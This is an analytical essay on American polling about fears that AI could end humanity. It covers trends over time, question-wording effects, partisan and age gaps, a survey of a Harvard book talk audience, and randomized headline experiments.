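Only a repeated question can show whether people changed their minds, and YouGov has repeated its question about AI ending the human race. The share of people who were concerned fell from 46% in April 2023, shortly after more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, to 36% by the end of 2024, as MarketingProfs reported from a survey of 1,110 adults. The fall is too large to be chance, but some of it may come from the questionnaire, because the 2023 survey asked about eight other causes and screened out people who thought extinction impossible. YouGov (2025) then found that concern had risen again since March 2025, so comparing only 2023 with 2026 would miss the dip.

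General feelings about AI were much steadier. In March 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,132 adults to pick words for how they felt about advances in AI, and 54% picked "cautious" and 47% "concerned". When YouGov (2026) asked again a year later, both figures were unchanged, and "skeptical" had fallen from 44% to 38%. Answers to other repeated questions suggest modest shifts against AI. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults. *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household* (Lange and Rozen, 2026) reports that worry about AI's spread rose from 68% in 2023 to 73%.

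Comparing answers to different questions from the same pollster can suggest a false trend. In its March 2026 poll of 1,397 adults, Quinnipiac found that 80% were concerned about AI, according to Texas Scorecard (2026). In September, 73% were concerned about AI threatening human survival. The seven-point difference does not show that concern fell during a summer of alarming news, because the September question was about a narrower fear. On a question Quinnipiac asked in both months, 53% of people in September expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

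Different pollsters can also get different results with the same wording. In June 2023, Elsey and Moss estimated that 59% of adults agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, 12% were neutral and 26% disagreed. Kestin and Soares cite a YouGov poll of 1,001 voters, conducted for the AI Policy Institute a month later, in which 70% agreed. The pollsters recruited people differently and may have offered different answer options, and these differences may have changed the result by about ten points.

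Pollsters can measure a wording effect directly by giving random groups different versions of a question. In 2023, YouGov did this with a proposed six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 57% with a plain question, 61% with one that mentioned the technology leaders' letter, and 60% with one that gave both sides. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, but each version went to only about 330 people, so chance could produce or hide a gap of seven points. The version that mentioned the letter had drawn 69% support in a larger poll earlier that month, so something other than its wording had changed, perhaps the sample, the surrounding questions or the news.

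The five recent polls each used a different question, and respondents were not randomly assigned to questions, so the polls can't show whether September's warnings changed anybody's mind. A pollster could find out by randomly splitting a new sample, asking one half the old question in its old position and the other half the new one.

### Party and age

Democrats are more likely than Republicans to call extinction from AI a high risk, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the question asked. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) breaks down each answer in the Politico poll by 2024 vote. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports how serious Democrats and Republicans think the risks are.

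| Answer | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity (Politico) | 17% | 17% | 0 |
| At least a moderate risk that it will (Politico) | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| High risk of extinction (ABC) | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| AI is bad for society (ABC) | 63% | 47% | 16 |
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |
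| High risk of greater economic inequality (ABC) | 66% | 36% | 30 |

Independents fell between the parties on extinction, at 34%. The party gap on extinction is the same size as the gap on whether AI is bad for society, so it may come from people's general opinion of AI rather than how they judged the warning. The widest gap is on inequality, which the parties argued about long before AI. President Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax, and some Republicans may have followed his lead, as some Florida voters seem to have followed commentators who dismissed the warnings about Hurricane Irma. Separate figures for people who follow politics closely would help test this, but the published results don't include them. CBS News found in September that views of AI did not closely follow age or party.

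In 2023, concern about AI varied more by age than by party. YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. But the younger group was also more concerned about the end of the human race in general (62% against 29%), so most of the age gap may have nothing to do with AI. The age groups were equally concerned about nuclear weapons and world war, so young people weren't simply more anxious about everything.

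People who used AI more often were more concerned about AI specifically. Among people who used AI tools at least somewhat often, 63% were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons. In late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% of people overall. Users may have seen abilities that surprised them, or they may be younger and read more about AI.

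Young people were more likely to believe in the danger, but no more likely to agree that it deserved priority. Rethink Priorities found in April 2023 that older people were less inclined to think AI was at all likely to cause human extinction. Two months later, Elsey and Moss estimated that people aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing this risk should be a global priority. Young people may have ranked climate change higher, or distrusted the technology executives who had signed the statement.

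### Machines, people and the sincerity of the warning

A person can fear that AI will end humanity without believing researchers' warnings about losing control of it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents feared human misuse of AI more than autonomous agents, and 33% feared autonomous agents more. Even if all of that 33% were among the 73% who were concerned about human survival, they would make up only 45% of the concerned group. At least 55% of that group therefore either feared human misuse more or had no opinion, though they may also worry about autonomous AI, as most respondents to the CBS poll did.

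In a Politico poll, about half of respondents said that AI leaders who warned of human deaths believed their own warnings, and 26% called the warnings marketing. A Quinnipiac poll found that 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

Distrust of AI company leaders can either lower or raise belief in their warnings, because they are building the systems they warn about. Distrust of the engineers who issue a tsunami warning gives residents a reason to doubt it, but those engineers don't create the hazard. Someone who thinks AI company leaders are dishonest may dismiss their warnings as a sales pitch, while someone who thinks they are reckless may be more afraid of what they are building. A survey that measured trust in AI companies with a single question would mix these two groups, and could find no effect of trust on belief even if there were strong effects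 in both directions.

### A book talk at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, about 180 people attended Nate Soares's talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes and then discussed the argument for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, who raised counterarguments he had collected beforehand. One was that language models learn from human writing and so may be better placed to understand human values. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

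Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience anonymously by phone or web link before and after the event. Attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that outsiders largely left AI companies alone. They also rated their confidence in that answer and their agreement with the Center for AI Safety's statement. Beforehand, 129 people answered, and 113 did afterwards. The investigators could match both sets of answers for 89 people.

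Among those 89, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Most people kept the same estimate, while 29 raised theirs and six lowered it. Confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%.

| Had heard of the argument before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
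|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The one remaining person had heard nothing before and, going by the totals, also raised their estimate. The groups had started with similar estimates, so the experts' estimates can't have stayed put because they were already near 100%. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to weigh the counterarguments. The experts may also have heard the arguments before, while newcomers had not. McGuire's model allows for both explanations, since knowledge can leave people with less new information to take in and also make them harder to persuade. However, the 60% of newcomers were only nine people, and only two experts lowered their estimates.

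The audience was far from typical. People chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93% already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. About half of the attendees are missing from the matched results. If their estimates did not change, the average change across the whole audience would be about three points rather than six.

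The answer format may have raised the estimates too. The middle option was 40–60%, described as roughly a coin flip, and people without a firm view tend to choose the middle. The AI researchers in 2023 typed in their own numbers, with a median of 5%. Someone who moved from the middle option to the next range could have been forming a first opinion, which would fit the newcomers' 0.8-point gain in confidence, the largest of any group.

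Kestin and Soares did not test what attendees understood, so the results can't show whether the talk made the argument clearer, more convincing or both. They asked only at the end how much people had heard before. Attendees who had just changed their minds might have decided that they must have known little, which would create some of the pattern in the table. No comparison group answered twice without hearing the talk, and the speaker was one of the two people who analysed the results. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to report higher estimates after hearing him. The results also don't show how long the change lasted.

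### Messages assigned at random

Random assignment would solve several of these problems. Field randomly assigned warnings to AI experts, but the increase in concern was too small to rule out chance. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran much larger experiments, with 10,800 people, for *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*. They randomly showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms. People remained much more concerned about the immediate harms.

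Those experiments show that a short message can raise concern in people who did not choose to read it, which the Harvard event could not show. But concern is the loosest measure of belief, and a headline leaves out most of the argument. Participants in headline experiments also cannot ask questions, and being able to ask them may be part of what changed minds at Harvard.

Organisers could test a talk's effect by admitting a random half of the people who register, then sending everyone the same survey a month later. If people's estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, as ratings of likelihood did in the German warning study, organisers would need about 280 people in each half to reliably detect a difference of six points. A single evening would be too small, but a series of talks could reach that number. The survey would also have to include comprehension questions, so that organisers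 could tell whether attendees had understood more or had only become more worried.

### Believing it without making it a priority

In Jain's poll, few of the voters who thought extinction likely made AI a priority. A quarter of voters thought extinction possible without making AI a priority. If they all belong to the 27% who thought it likely, only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and ranked AI among their top two issues. The other 4% of voters who ranked it there would have had some other reason to care about AI, such as jobs. On that assumption, about 7% of those who thought extinction likely ranked AI in their top two, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Rounding makes these shares uncertain, but believing that everyone may die seems to have made surprisingly little difference to which issues voters prioritized.

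One explanation is that many of the answers are shallow. A respondent who has never thought about extinction can still tick "likely" and then forget about it. Rethink Priorities warned in 2023 that questions on such an unfamiliar subject may produce "pseudo-opinions". The large shifts in answers when the wording changed fit that view, as do the concern about alien invasion and the low level of everyday worry. In April 2023, YouGov found that 46% were concerned about AI ending humanity, while Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects in their daily lives. Jain and his colleagues at The Argument also described opinion on AI as still forming.

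The alternative is that people mean what they say but see nothing they can do. Ron Theusch, the truck driver who brought up "Terminator" in the AP-NORC poll, also told the Los Angeles Times, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Models of warning response predict this. In Lindell and Perry's model, people who accept a threat still need to find an action that seems worth taking, and warnings about advanced AI rarely offer the public one. Continuing to use chatbots isn't a sign of insincerity either, though SmarterArticles finds it striking that worried people do so. One person who stops gives up the chatbot without noticeably lowering the risk of extinction.

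People did support action when pollsters proposed it. Quinnipiac found that 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. These answers fit the view that people believe the warning but lack a way to act on it. However, agreeing with a safety standard in a survey requires nothing of respondents, so these answers are weaker evidence than a vote or a donation would be.

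Polls might also understate a belief if people hide it for fear of looking foolish. Rethink Priorities tested this by asking respondents what percentage of other Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years. Respondents guessed 18% on average, with a median of 13%, while 9% said they thought so themselves. The gap could mean that some people were hiding their own view, but most people are probably poor at guessing what others think.

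Everyday harms seem to affect how people feel more than the prospect of extinction does. In the same survey, expecting AI to do more harm than good was more strongly associated with worry than expecting extinction was. Rethink Priorities suggested that job losses are easier to imagine than extinction, and that people feel they have more control over them. Jain similarly argued that the danger stays theoretical until people see effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then move quickly. On this account, a voter who puts prices ahead of AI isn't careless about extinction, because a top-two question makes her choose between prices she pays every week and a danger she has never seen.

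Researchers could distinguish shallow answers from helplessness by interviewing the same people twice. If many of those who call extinction likely in March call it unlikely in April, with no relevant news in between, their first answers were shallow. If their answers hold, researchers could tell a random half of them about one specific thing a voter can do, such as asking a candidate about a named bill, and then ask all of them to rank issues by importance. If helplessness was keeping AI low in the ranking, AI should rise among those who heard about the bill. If it doesn't, the believers probably either don't think the bill would help or care more about something else.
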